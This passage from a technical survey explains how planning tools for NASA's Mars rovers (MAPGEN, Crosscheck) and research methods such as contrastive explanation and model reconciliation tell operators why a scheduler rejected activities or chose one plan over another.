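3. Look for the smallest set that includes at least one activity from each pair.

The third step is a computer science problem called vertex cover. The software uses a fast approximate method that never selects more than twice as many activities as necessary.

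In the spectrometer case, two pairs of activities could not overlap: the existing APXS reading and the Mössbauer reading, and the Mössbauer switch-on and the radio pass. When the switch-on is replaced by the reading it belongs to, the Mössbauer reading is in both pairs. The software therefore recommended unplanning only that reading, inserting the new APXS reading, and then planning the Mössbauer reading again. The planner moved the Mössbauer reading to after the pass, and the operator did not have to give up anything.

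If the first suggestion fails, the software offers a more drastic one. The operator switches MAPGEN to a relaxed mode, which removes all the planner's ordering choices but still enforces the science constraints. They then drag the activities on either side of the gap apart by the distance given in the explanation, restore full enforcement, and try the insertion again. If that fails too, they will probably have to drop an activity already in the plan, and deciding which one takes scientific judgement.

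The software does not test its recommendations before displaying them. Following one may create a new conflict elsewhere in the plan, or the planner's limited search may fail to find a new place for an activity that the operator removed. Bresina and Morris were still debating whether to test recommendations first. A complete test could require repairing the whole plan, and they thought operators would learn from working through the conflicts one at a time. But an operator facing an uplink deadline might prefer a slower recommendation that is known to work.

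Operators already used workarounds of this kind. Barrett and Starbird (2006), in *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning*, report that operators sometimes deleted a radio pass temporarily so that they could move a chain of activities past it. Forgetting to put the pass back would have been a major mistake. To swap two activities, they often had to delete one, move the other, and reinsert the first. Barrett and Starbird thought these steps wasted time and added to the training that operators needed.

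Their alternative was to let operators break any constraint and repair the plan afterwards. The software would enforce only the constraints that the plan currently satisfied, and it would do no searching, so a given command would always work the same way. This removes many of the refusals that need explaining, but an inconsistent plan must still be diagnosed, and Barrett and Starbird acknowledge that finding the constraints at fault is "a nontrivial problem".

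Because Bresina and Morris's recommendations only change the order of activities, they leave out some simple repairs. In the panorama example, swapping the heater test and the calibration solves the problem. If the scientists had required the heater test to come first, the swap would be impossible, and the obvious repair would be to shorten the panorama by 10 minutes, which the software would not suggest. Bresina and Morris contrast their approach with a 2004 scheduling system by S. F. Smith, Cortellessa and others, which suggested changes to the requests themselves, such as a shorter task or a later due date. An operator who asks what to change could need either kind of answer.

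### Failures the method does not explain

The method covers conflicts that appear before the planner tries any specific time for the new activity. In the spectrometer case, the new reading's constraints alone contradicted the existing plan.

An activity can pass that check and still fail at the time the operator chose. If the panorama lasted 100 minutes instead of 150, it could start at any time from 120 to 160. Choosing 180 would create a new loop, 180 + 100 + 40 − 300 = 20, because that start is 20 minutes too late. Bresina and Morris note that the software could find such a conflict by temporarily adding the chosen time to the network.

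A failure is harder to explain when the possible times are ruled out for different reasons. Suppose a 50-minute activity has to fit into a 100-minute window and can't overlap a radio pass that occupies minutes 45 to 60. The window is long enough for the activity, so the simple temporal network contains no conflict. But the gap before the pass is 5 minutes too short, and the gap after it is 10 minutes too short. A full explanation has to combine both conflicts, because a simple temporal network can't represent the choice between placing the activity before the pass and placing it after. If the planner also backtracks through many placements of other activities before it fails, the explanation has to account for those attempts too.

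Bresina and Morris focused on conflicts that arise before placement because these seemed to puzzle operators often, and because the other failures raise many of the same issues. Their method can't explain why MAPGEN rejected an activity if the search simply reached its effort limit, since there may be no conflict to find.

### What the summary can hide

Bresina and colleagues warned in 2005 that part of a compressed explanation might itself be hard to understand, and suggested letting operators expand any part on demand. The spectrometer case shows why this would be useful. After merging, the new APXS reading appears as a single block of 31,159 seconds. The longer version of the loop shows that 1,719 of those seconds, nearly 29 minutes, fall between the instrument's switch-off and the end of the activity. Removing them would have resolved a shortage of 10 minutes, though not one of four and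 a half hours.

The message also leaves out the eight hours of data collection for the existing APXS reading, which took up most of the time before the pass. Shortening the two readings by a total of about 4 hours 33 minutes would have made room without reordering, if the scientists had accepted it. The phrase "science constraints or pins" does not suggest that option. The omission is reasonable if the operator knows the plan well, and the timeline shows the reading's length. A scientist at the approval meeting, or a colleague who takes over mid-shift, would learn less from the message.

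### Testing and later use

Bresina and Morris implemented the method in a stand-alone version of MAPGEN, which showed the explanation and recommendations in a dialog window after an operation failed. They were still examining conflicts from the rover mission to find out how often the recommendations worked, and give no success rate. They did not test the explanations with operators. They considered a user study ideal for showing whether the method made operators more effective, but there were very few potential participants, and they were busy running missions.

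Bresina and Morris's paper shows that software can reduce a real 49-constraint conflict to a short, accurate explanation, and that the advice worked in that case. It provides no evidence that operators understood the explanation or found repairs faster with it. They hoped to add the method to Curiosity's planning system and collect feedback from the rover's operators.

A related system later helped to plan LADEE, a NASA mission that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014. In *Activity Planning for a Lunar Orbital Mission*, Bresina describes the mission's planning tool, LASS, and its constraint engine, Dynamic Europa. The engine detected violations and recommended new times for activities, and operators could accept all or some of the moves. One plan covered 104 hours and had 1,486 activities and 551 constraints that users had entered. Bresina, who was also the mission's lead tactical planner,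 reports that Dynamic Europa made planning more effective. LASS was the only tool in the Ensemble family to use the engine, so Curiosity's operators did not have it. As he describes it, the feature gave operators a list of moves to approve but did not explain the conflict as the 2006 method did.

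## Explaining why a scheduler dropped an activity: Crosscheck

Unlike MAPGEN's planner, Perseverance's schedulers don't backtrack. They try to place each activity once, in a fixed order, and never move it later in that run. If a scheduler can't place an activity, software can rebuild the partial schedule that existed at that moment and work out what prevented the placement. A ground tool called Crosscheck does this for Copilot's schedules.

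### One attempt per activity

Copilot and the Onboard Planner share a core algorithm designed for the rover's limited computer. That computer runs at 133 MHz, and about 90 software tasks share it, according to Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, therefore chose a greedy algorithm, which schedules activities one at a time without considering what later ones will need. Before landing, the developers conservatively estimated that even this would take 60 seconds per run, and backtracking would have taken much longer. Gaines reports that runs averaged 6 seconds in the first year of use.

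Copilot runs on far faster computers and could have backtracked, but its developers gave it the same restriction as the onboard scheduler so that the team would be ready when that scheduler took over. Because the two share an algorithm, the team can also use a failure on the ground to anticipate one on Mars while there is still time to change the plan.

The scheduler handles each activity in two phases:

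1. It calculates the valid intervals for each constraint, meaning the stretches of time in which that constraint holds for the whole duration of the activity. It then keeps only the times that all the constraints have in common. The constraints at this stage cover time windows, dependencies on other activities, exclusive devices, data volume and radio passes. They also cover the rover states that the activity needs or changes, such as whether the drill is stowed.
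2. Within those times, it looks for a start that keeps the battery above its minimum charge and the peak power below its maximum. The start must also leave room for any wake-up, shutdown and heating that the activity requires.

If either phase leaves no possible time, the scheduler drops the activity and moves on to the next. Otherwise, it schedules the activity to start as close as possible to a preferred time, which defaults to the start of the time window.

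Rabideau and Benowitz acknowledge that this method sometimes drops an activity that could have fitted. In their example, two activities can't overlap. The higher-priority one can run at any time, but the other has to start at time zero. The scheduler places the higher-priority activity at time zero, the earliest time available, and then has nowhere to put the other. Both would have fitted if the higher-priority activity had started later. So a dropped activity didn't fit around the activities already placed, but the sol may have had room for it if they had been placed differently.

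The order matters a great deal, and ground software sets it. Mandatory activities come before optional ones, and an activity has to come after any activity it depends on. Within those rules, the software starts from rough guidelines and then adjusts the order. *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2020) reports that Copilot does this with repeated simulations and squeaky wheel optimisation, a method that gives higher priority to activities that fared badly in the last attempt. An operator can therefore lose an activity because of a ranking that nobody on the team chose. MAPGEN's operators had a similar problem with the ordering choices its planner made.

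### Finding the step where the activity stops fitting

Suppose a plan has 16 activities and the post-drive imaging comes last in the order. The scheduler places the other 15 and then finds no room for the imaging. Any of the 15 could be responsible, alone or in combination.

Crosscheck narrows this down by moving the imaging to earlier steps and rerunning the scheduler. In a trial at step 8, the scheduler places the first seven activities and then tries to place the imaging. Those seven end up where they were in the full schedule, because the scheduler doesn't look ahead and never moves an activity it has placed. So the trial shows whether the imaging would still have fitted at that point.

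The aim is to find the earliest step at which the imaging fails. Crosscheck uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible steps with each trial. If the first failure is at step 6, the search goes like this:

| Trial at step | Activities placed first | Does the imaging fit? | Possible first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | No | Steps 1 to 8 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | Steps 5 to 8 |
| 6 | 5 | No | Step 5 or 6 |
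| 5 | 4 | Yes | Step 6 |

The imaging fits after four activities but not after five, so placing the fifth activity, the drive, kept the imaging from fitting. Doubling the number of activities adds only one trial, so a plan with 64 activities would need six trials.

*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) treats the activity placed just before the first failure as being in direct conflict with the one that failed. If a drive is in direct conflict with an imaging activity, for example, the operator can change the constraints on the drive, on the imaging, or on something placed before the drive so that the drive moves. If an activity fails at step 1, with nothing else in the plan, no other activity is in direct conflict with it. The operator then has to change the failed activity's constraints or, if it needs a rover state that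 nothing provides, add an activity that provides it.

Changing activities 6 to 15 should make no difference, since the imaging failed before the scheduler reached them. But if the operator moves the drive and the imaging then fits at step 6, the scheduler might drop the ninth activity instead. The operator would learn this only by running the scheduler and Crosscheck again.

### Does a blocked activity stay blocked?

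The binary search assumes that if the imaging fails at one step, it also fails at every later step. Otherwise, the search could discard the half of the range that contains the earliest failure. This assumption may not hold, because although each new activity uses up time, energy or devices, some activities also make others possible.

The imaging depends on the drive and has to follow it, but the trial at step 4 does not yet include the drive. If the scheduler enforced the dependency, the imaging would fail at step 4 only because there was no drive to follow, and it might fit again once the drive was added. Crosscheck therefore includes a dependency in a trial only if the trial also includes the activity depended on.

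Required states need a stricter rule, because several activities can sometimes provide the same state. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the third activity in the order needs a state that either the first or the second can set. If a trial included only the first, and the first couldn't be scheduled, the third would fail even though the second might have provided the state. Crosscheck therefore adds the requirement only when the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

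Under these rules, a dependency or required state can make an activity harder to place in later trials, but never easier. The paper has no such rule for wake periods and heating, which activities can share. Chi and colleagues explain that an activity that fits inside an existing wake period doesn't need a new one, and that the scheduler may be able to extend existing heating instead of starting another preheat. An activity placed later in the order could therefore reduce the additional wake time or heating that the imaging needs.

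Lower energy use would not be enough to break the assumption if the scheduler checked every possible time, because a battery that can support two activities in one wake period can also support either of them alone at the same time. But to save computation, the method chosen for the rover, Probe, tests only the start time nearest the preferred time in each candidate interval. Chi and colleagues note that it can miss valid times elsewhere in the interval.

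An invented case shows how this could defeat the search. An image can start at any time from 10:00 to 14:00, with 10:00 preferred, and the rover is asleep throughout. The battery is at 42 per cent at 10:00 and must stay above 40. Waking up and taking the image would use 5 points, so the image fails. By noon the battery would have recharged to 52 per cent, but the scheduler does not test a noon start at this step. The next activity in the order is an engineering check that has to run from 12:00 to 13:00. Once the check is placed, the scheduler divides the image's window around the new wake period and tests a start in each part. The check leaves the battery at 46 per cent, and taking the image while the rover is already awake uses only 2 more points, so the image now fits, one step after it failed.

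Shared heating could have a similar effect through peak power. A preheat draws a lot of power at once, so running it alongside another demanding activity might exceed the limit. If an earlier activity had already warmed the same hardware, it might only need to be kept warm, which could draw less power.

In cases like these, Crosscheck might miss the earliest failure. The result would still be useful, because the search always ends at a step where the activity fails. Unless that is step 1, the activity fitted one step earlier, so the activity named as the conflict did stop it from fitting. But the operator could no longer assume that later activities are irrelevant, since adjusting one of them might create a wake period that the failed activity could share. The published descriptions of Crosscheck don't cover this problem, so it is unclear how often it arises in real plans.

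### Finding the constraints that conflict

After Crosscheck finds the first failure, it determines which constraints left no room. Suppose the plan runs from 10:00 to 18:00 and the imaging takes 30 minutes. The second activity in the order is an atmospheric observation that occupies the mast from 14:30 until the end of the plan. The drive, which is fifth, ends at 15:15. A radio pass lasts from 16:00 to 16:15.

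| Constraint on the imaging | Valid intervals |
|---|---|
| Time window | 13:00 to 15:00 |
| Must follow the drive | 15:15 to 18:00 |
| Needs the mast | 10:00 to 14:30 |
| Can't overlap the radio pass | 10:00 to 16:00, 16:15 to 18:00 |

Crosscheck first looks for a constraint that rules out the imaging without help from any other. Here every constraint allows at least 30 minutes, so it goes on to pairs. Four of the six pairs leave enough time, but two don't:

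- The time window closes 15 minutes before the drive ends.
- The mast becomes unavailable 45 minutes before the drive ends.

Crosscheck stops after reporting both conflicts. If every pair had left enough time, it would have tried sets of three, then four, and so on. Each reported set is a minimal nogood.

It helps to see both conflicts together. An operator who saw only the first might extend the time window to 16:00, run the scheduler again, and only then discover that the mast was busy. This could happen to operators using MAPGEN's Constraint Editor, which displayed one conflict at a time. An operator who sees both conflicts can see that the drive is involved in each. If the drive ended at 14:00, the imaging could run from 14:00 to 14:30 and satisfy all four constraints.

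Crosscheck can still fail to report every conflict at once. If the atmospheric observation had come after the drive in the order, the mast would have been free at step 6, and Crosscheck would have reported only the conflict with the time window. Crosscheck also stops at the smallest number of constraints that produces a conflict, so it doesn't report a conflict among three constraints while any pair conflicts.

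Three constraints can conflict when no two of them do, but only if at least one has a gap in its valid times. If each constraint allowed a single unbroken interval, any time within both the interval that opens last and the one that closes first would satisfy them all, so checking those two would be enough. Suppose the 30-minute imaging has a window from 13:00 to 14:00, the mast is busy from 13:30, and a radio pass runs from 13:10 to 13:20. The window and the mast leave 13:00 to 13:30, the window and the pass leave 13:20 to 14:00, and the mast and the pass leave the whole morning. All three leave only two 10-minute slots, which are too short for the imaging.

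In the worst case, Crosscheck has to test every combination of constraints, and *n* constraints have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. It also repeats some calculations as the combinations get larger, so Agrawal and colleagues give its worst-case running time as O(*n*2<sup>*n*</sup>). Twenty separate constraints would have more than a million combinations. Crosscheck avoids this by first merging constraints of the same type, such as several required states. The paper lists seven types, which have only 127 possible combinations. In realistic plans, the largest conflict the developers had seen involved three constraints.

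After the search, Crosscheck looks up the details that the merging left out. It identifies which devices or states are constrained by both the failed activity and the activity placed just before the failure, and displays them with the conflict.

QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker described in 2001, is faster than Crosscheck's search. It repeatedly divides the constraints into groups, so it can find a minimal conflict without testing every combination. The Crosscheck developers considered using it in future but noted that finding conflicts wasn't slowing their tool down. In its basic form, QuickXplain returns one minimal conflict per run, so the operator with the imaging problem would have seen only one of the two pairs. The slower search finds both, and with so few types of constraint it takes little extra time.

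### What the operator sees

Operators enter activities and constraints in COCPIT, the mission's shared planning tool, then ask Copilot for a schedule. COCPIT marks any activities that failed and links to Crosscheck.

Crosscheck shows the schedule at each step on five timelines. The first three show the activities placed so far, those still waiting, and those that have failed. The other two show energy use and peak power. An operator can select any activity to return to the step where the scheduler tried to place it. For activities that were placed or failed, the operator can also see the valid intervals for each constraint and the times that remained after combining them.

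A failed activity also has a note that gives the step where it first failed and the constraints that conflicted. In one example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an activity first fails at step 2 because its time window conflicts with the limits on what can run during a radio pass. The scheduler had placed the pass at step 1. Science planners can't move the pass or change which activities are compatible with it, so their only realistic option is to change the activity's time window.

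Some constraints are harder to change than others. Operators set time windows and dependencies in COCPIT, but an activity's required devices and states come from a shared dictionary of activity types. In another example, an activity failed because it needed the drill to be stowed and nothing earlier in the plan had stowed it. The operator would normally keep that requirement and either add an activity to stow the drill or make sure the rover started the plan with the drill already stowed.

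Crosscheck leaves this judgement to the operator. It identifies the conflicting constraints, but the version its developers described in 2020 did not recommend a particular change. They hoped to add recommendations later. Bresina and Morris's method for MAPGEN offered a specific repair and stated how much time was missing. With Crosscheck, operators can work out the shortage from the valid intervals. In the imaging example, the time window closes at 15:00 and the drive ends at 15:15, so a 30-minute activity would need the window to stay open until 15:45.

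### Shortages of energy and power

Activities that pass the first phase can still fail in the second. Scheduling the activity might use up the battery charge, exceed the peak power limit, or violate the minimum time that the rover must stay asleep or awake. A preheat might also fall outside the hours when its heater can operate, or outside the plan. The scheduler records the reason for rejecting each start time it tests, and Crosscheck lists every distinct reason.

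These reasons apply only to the times that the scheduler tested. For the image that failed at 10:00, Crosscheck would report a lack of energy, although the image could have run at noon. An operator might conclude that the sol had no energy to spare and give up the image, when changing its preferred start to noon would have been enough. MAPGEN's *Plan all* had a similar problem, since it could leave out an activity because the search had ended too soon. The practical effect of Crosscheck's limitation may be small. When Chi and colleagues compared the Probe method with one that checks whole intervals, the more thorough method was only slightly better at placing the next activity.

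Energy shortages are also hard to attribute to a single activity, because everything the rover does draws on the same battery. Suppose the battery has 20 points of charge to spare, and three activities use 8, 6 and 4 points. The imaging needs 5 points, but only 2 are left. Saving 3 points on any of the three activities would leave enough for the imaging.

The search for the first failure would nevertheless single out one of them, whichever happened to use the last of the spare charge. After the first two activities, 6 points remain and the imaging still fits, so the search would identify the third, which used the least energy. If the scheduler had placed the same activities in the opposite order, the search would have identified the one that used 8 points.

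Crosscheck therefore also lists energy use by activity. The operator picks a time on the energy timeline and sees how much each activity has used since the start of the plan, with the largest first. Agrawal and colleagues show one such list for a plan at 8:50 in the morning. Preheating the rover's mobility hardware had used about 232 watt-hours, and preheating the arm about 162. Together they made up more than 90 per cent of the total, and the scheduler had added both itself. To save that energy, an operator would have to work out which activities needed the heat and move them to a warmer time of day.

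The list can also include activities that have nothing to do with the shortage. Suppose the rover drives in the morning and then sleeps until its battery is full at 13:00. At 17:00, an observation fails for lack of energy. The drive might be at the top of the list, but cancelling it would not help, because the battery would be full at 13:00 either way and only the energy used after that affects the observation. The developers knew this and planned to limit the list to relevant activities.

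Peak power is simpler because it depends only on the activities running at the same moment. The operator can pick a time and see how much power each activity is drawing. Moving one of the larger loads to another time may solve the problem.

### What the planners thought of it

While developing Crosscheck, its developers held weekly sessions with the science planners who would use it. The planners built plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners responded positively and could usually tell what to change just by reading the notes on the failed activities. The valid intervals gave them more context and showed them how to adjust a time window to suit the other constraints.

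They had more trouble with the terminology. Planners without a background in scheduling did not know what a "valid interval" was. To understand everything on the display, they also had to know something about how Copilot worked, especially that it scheduled activities in order of priority. The developers concluded that new users would need further in-depth training before the landing. Some of this is hard to avoid, since "first failure step" means little to someone who thinks the scheduler considers the whole plan at once.

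This feedback suggests that planners liked the explanations and could act on them, but the evidence is limited. It comes from the tool's developers, who don't report the number of participants or a success rate and didn't compare planners' performance with and without Crosscheck. An experienced planner might have found many of the same repairs by looking at the timeline in COCPIT. The paper also concludes that Crosscheck helps users build a model of how the scheduler behaves, but it reports no test of whether they could predict a schedule.

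The mission adopted the tool. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021), written by the tool's developers, describes it as part of the ground system that supported daily operations by March 2021, weeks after the landing. Connell and colleagues still included it among the mission's ground tools in 2025.

### Comparison with Rosetta and MAPGEN

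The closest forerunner of Crosscheck was a display for Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet orbiter. In *Activity-based Scheduling of Science Campaigns for the Rosetta Orbiter*, Chien, Rabideau and colleagues (2015) describe the mission's scheduler, which they adapted from a general planning system called ASPEN. The Rosetta scheduler also placed activities by priority. Users could view a static picture of each round of scheduling, along with the valid intervals for each activity.

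The Rosetta display didn't identify the point at which an activity would first have failed or the constraints in conflict, so operators had to diagnose the problem by comparing the intervals by eye. This was easier than it would have been for Perseverance, because Rosetta's science campaigns competed for resources but did not depend on one another. Operators only had to find out which campaign had taken the resource they needed. On Perseverance, an activity can also fail because a drive ended too late or a drill wasn't stowed.

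Both 2020 papers on Crosscheck also contrast it with MAPGEN, which they incorrectly say did not explicitly indicate why the planner couldn't achieve a desired result. MAPGEN could display nogoods, as Bresina and colleagues describe. Operators didn't use them during plan construction, probably because they were too long. Crosscheck added an explanation short enough for operators to use while building a plan.

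Crosscheck's explanation can be so short largely because Perseverance's scheduler gives each activity it schedules a fixed time. MAPGEN kept its plans flexible, so a conflict could involve a long chain of activities that could all still move. Crosscheck can show the result of a whole chain of earlier decisions as a single fact, such as a drive that ends at 15:15.

The explanation therefore doesn't cover why the drive ends at 15:15. To find out, the operator has to select the drive, go back to the step where the scheduler placed it, and look at its valid intervals. These might show that the drive was waiting for another activity, which the operator would then have to examine in the same way. Crosscheck has no failure note for the drive because the scheduler was able to place it.

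## Answering "why this plan and not another?"

MAPGEN's conflict explanations and Crosscheck's notes both start from a failure, but often nothing has failed and someone wants to know whether a different plan would have been better. Bresina and colleagues wanted software like MAPGEN to answer such questions, such as what to remove, in priority order, to allow a longer drive, or which parts of a panorama would fit.

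In the small plan below, the rover has 270 minutes, from 11:30 until a radio pass at 16:00, and does one thing at a time. It must make either a short drive to a nearby rock or a long drive to a more distant one, and any imaging must come after the drive. The battery starts at 92 per cent, and the team would like at least 60 per cent left at the pass. The scores show the value an invented planner assigns to each item.

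| Item | Time | Battery used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 60 min | 8% | 5 |
| Atmospheric observation | 45 min | 3% | 2 |
| Short drive | 90 min | 15% | 0 |
| Long drive | 150 min | 25% | 3 |
| Imaging after the drive | 30 min | 3% | 4 |
| Battery reserve of 60% | – | – | 4 |

The best plan takes the short drive and includes everything else. It lasts 225 minutes, leaves the battery at 63 per cent and scores 15. With the long drive, the same activities would take 285 minutes and leave 53 per cent.

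Suppose a scientist asks why the rover isn't taking the long drive. The planner placed every activity in its plan, so there is no failure note. The operator could put in the long drive and run a scheduler like Perseverance's. If the scheduler places the remote science, the atmospheric observation and the drive in that order, the drive ends at 15:45 and the imaging fails. The operator would learn from the failure note that the imaging can't both follow the drive and finish before the pass. But the note wouldn't show that dropping the atmospheric observation would make room for the imaging but still leave the battery below its reserve, or that dropping the remote science would solve both problems.

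Smith pointed out in 2012 that some questions about a plan take much more work to answer than others. Software can explain why an activity is in the plan by tracing what the activity makes possible. To say what would happen if a drive started an hour later, it has to change the plan and simulate the result. To explain why the plan doesn't satisfy a preference, it probably has to plan again with the preference enforced and compare the two plans.

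*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) automates the easy kind of answer. It uses information from the planning model to construct arguments for why an action is in the plan or how the plan reaches a goal. Its case study is the blocks world, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks. In the rover plan, such an argument might be that the drive takes the rover to the rock it has to photograph.

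Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) observe in *Explainable Planning* that people who ask "why did you do that?" about a short plan usually have an alternative in mind. Their real question is contrastive, of the form "why this rather than that?"

### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Software can answer a contrastive question by making the planner adopt the operator's alternative. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn this idea into a general procedure. For the rover plan, it works like this:

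1. The operator asks why the plan has the short drive rather than the long one.
2. The software adds a constraint that the plan must include the long drive.
3. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
4. The software checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side, with the differences highlighted.

The best plan that includes the long drive leaves out the remote science and scores 13, against 15 for the original plan. The operator can now tell the scientist what the mission would give up to include the long drive.

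If the scientist objects to losing the remote science, the operator can add a second constraint to keep it. The planner then drops the battery reserve and the atmospheric observation, and the score falls to 12. Krarup and colleagues write the restricted problem as Π × φ, where Π is the original problem and φ is the operator's constraint. Adding another constraint gives (Π × φ<sub>1</sub>) × φ<sub>2</sub>. Every plan for a restricted problem is also a valid plan for the original.

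The software writes the constraint into the problem, so the planner needs no changes. To force the long drive, for example, the software can add a marker that is set when the drive finishes and make that marker one of the goals. To limit the drive to certain hours, it can make the drive require a second marker that is on only during those hours. This works with any planner that accepts PDDL2.1, a standard language for planning problems with durations and numerical quantities.

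*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier prototype, argues that reusing the planner matters in safety-critical work because users there would not accept an explanation from a planner or model other than the ones they trust. Smith co-authored both papers.

Krarup and colleagues chose which questions to support by showing 15 people animated plans and collecting their questions. About 90 per cent of the 168 questions were contrastive and concerned a particular decision. Only 24 were about the timing or order of events. Operators working with a scheduler would probably ask more of those, since the scheduler mainly sets times.

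The method assumes only that the operator and the planner use the same names for activities and objects, so that the software can express the operator's question as a constraint. The operator doesn't need to provide a complete alternative plan or explain why they expected something else.

Answering a question means planning again with a restriction added, which took little extra time in most of the tests. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems, and the median increase in the time to find a first plan was under 4 seconds. But for 86 of the restricted problems, the planner neither found a plan within its time limit, usually three minutes, nor proved that none existed. An operator would then not know whether the alternative was impossible or the planner needed more time.

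### When the comparison misleads

The comparison can mislead the operator if the planner doesn't search thoroughly. Suppose the team values the long drive at 6 instead of 3. The best plan with the long drive then scores 16, which beats the original plan's 15. A planner that doesn't search thoroughly might miss this plan and propose the original. When the operator asks about the long drive, the same planner might find only the version that gives up the battery reserve and the imaging, which scores 13. The operator would see 15 against 13 and reject the long drive, even though the best plan includes it.

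Planners do miss better plans. In the benchmark tests, many of the random constraints on the harder problems led to a better plan than the original, and in the most extreme case the new plan was about a third shorter. Krarup and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a sceptical user can improve the plan by questioning it. That's fair, but the user benefits only when the planner finds the better plan. If it returns a worse plan for the user's alternative, that proves little unless the planner can guarantee the best plan.

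Perseverance's operators can already ask contrastive questions manually by changing the constraints and running Copilot again. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the scheduler does not backtrack, so the result shows what this scheduler would do with the alternative, but it may not be the best plan that contains the alternative. An operator trying to predict the rover's schedule needs to know what the scheduler will do, while a scientist deciding whether the long drive is worthwhile needs to see the best plan.

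Even an accurate comparison of two plans can fail to explain why they differ. Fox and colleagues give an example from a planning competition, in which two rovers divide the work of collecting a rock sample, collecting a soil sample and taking a photograph. The user asks why the first rover, rather than the second, takes the rock sample. When the first rover is barred from taking it, the planner finds a plan that lasts about 63 time units instead of 53. The original is clearly better, but the second rover does all the work in the new plan, and the user may wonder why.

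Fox and colleagues then forced the planner to use the first rover for something, and it added a pointless drive to the same plan. The real explanation was in the problem's description, and comparing plan lengths would not have revealed it. The first rover couldn't reach the soil site, and only the second had a suitable camera for the photograph, so the rock sample was the only job the first rover could do.

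As with the pointless drive, a planner can satisfy the operator's constraint without using the suggested action for anything, or undo the action straight away. Krarup and colleagues left this problem for future work.

### Correcting the operator's beliefs

Contrastive explanation takes the operator's expectation as given, whereas *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) looks for its cause. In this account, a good plan seems wrong because the operator's beliefs about the machine or its situation differ from the planner's model, so the explanation corrects those beliefs.

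The plan is optimal in the planner's model but not in the operator's. The software looks for a set of corrections to the operator's model, all consistent with the planner's, that makes the plan optimal there too. The smallest such set is a *minimally complete explanation*. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps this optimality requirement. The plan must be optimal, not just workable, because the operator might otherwise still see a better one.

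Chakraborti and colleagues worked with simpler problems that had no durations, but the same reasoning applies to the rover plan. Suppose the operator believes that the long drive takes 120 minutes and uses 17 per cent of the battery. The planner's figures are 150 minutes and 25 per cent. By the operator's figures, the rover could take the long drive, do everything else and keep its reserve, for a score of 18. The planner's choice of the short drive looks like a mistake. The software tries the possible corrections, starting with the smallest:

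| Correction | Best plan according to the corrected beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long drive and everything else | 18 |
| The long drive takes 150 minutes | Long drive, without the atmospheric observation | 16 |
| The long drive uses 25% of the battery | Short drive and everything else | 15 |

The last correction makes the planner's plan the best one, so the search can stop. The explanation is just that the long drive uses 25 per cent of the battery, not 17.

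However, the operator still has the wrong duration. Suppose the team now offers to give up the battery reserve. The operator will expect the long drive and all the other activities to fit, because they total 255 minutes by the operator's figures, but they take 285 in the planner's model. The explanation fully accounted for one plan but left uncorrected an error that makes the operator's next forecast wrong.

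Chakraborti and colleagues see leaving out such differences as a strength, and compare it to how doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. Leaving them out keeps explanations short, which matters in a six-hour shift. But an operator who has to predict tomorrow's plan may need the details that today's plan didn't depend on.

A later correction can even undo a minimal explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but the user doesn't know that. The plan makes sense to a user who learns only that the arm has to be tucked, but if they later learn that the torso has to be down as well, the plan seems to lack a step. A stricter type of explanation, called *minimally monotonic*, includes enough facts that no further correction can make the plan look wrong.

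These guarantees rest on demanding assumptions. The software needs a model of the operator's beliefs in the same formal language as its own model, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume it has one. They also assume the operator can find the best plan as reliably as the planner can. A mission would have to work out the beliefs of many people in different roles, and those beliefs change as people learn.

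The method also requires the planner's plan to be optimal, which Perseverance's scheduler doesn't guarantee. The scheduler places activities one at a time and never moves them afterward, so an operator who knows every duration and heating rule could still expect a better schedule than it produces. Correcting this operator's beliefs about the rover wouldn't help, because they are missing a fact about the algorithm.

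Computing the corrections can be slow, since the software may have to find an optimal plan for every set of corrections it tries. Ten differences between the two models give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets. On one blocks-world problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also tested four problems from a benchmark about planetary rovers, with ten differences in each. The minimally complete explanations contained one or two facts, and the software found them in 13 to 105 seconds using a search heuristic. The monotonic explanations were just as short but took 34 to 63 minutes, which is far too long for an approval meeting.

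The smallest correction isn't always unique. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

A more serious danger is that the planner's model may be wrong, rather than the operator's. Curiosity's activities tended to finish early, so an operator who expects a drive planned at 150 minutes to take only 120 may be right, but the software would treat this belief as an error. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to dispute an explanation and have the planner's model updated, and a mission would need that option. They also warn that the software could deceive people with convenient falsehoods if its corrections did not have to match the planner's model.

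### Listing the possible trades

A team deciding whether to take the long drive needs to see all the ways to fit it into the plan. Goal-conflict explanation calculates which desired properties of a plan exclude one another. Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and others developed it for planning problems with more goals than any plan can achieve, which is the normal situation on a Mars rover. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presents a tool for exploring plans using these explanations.

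*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of set the method relies on. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller group within it. It resembles a minimal nogood, with goals in place of constraints. A *minimal correction set* is a group of goals the team can give up to make the rest achievable, with no goal given up needlessly.

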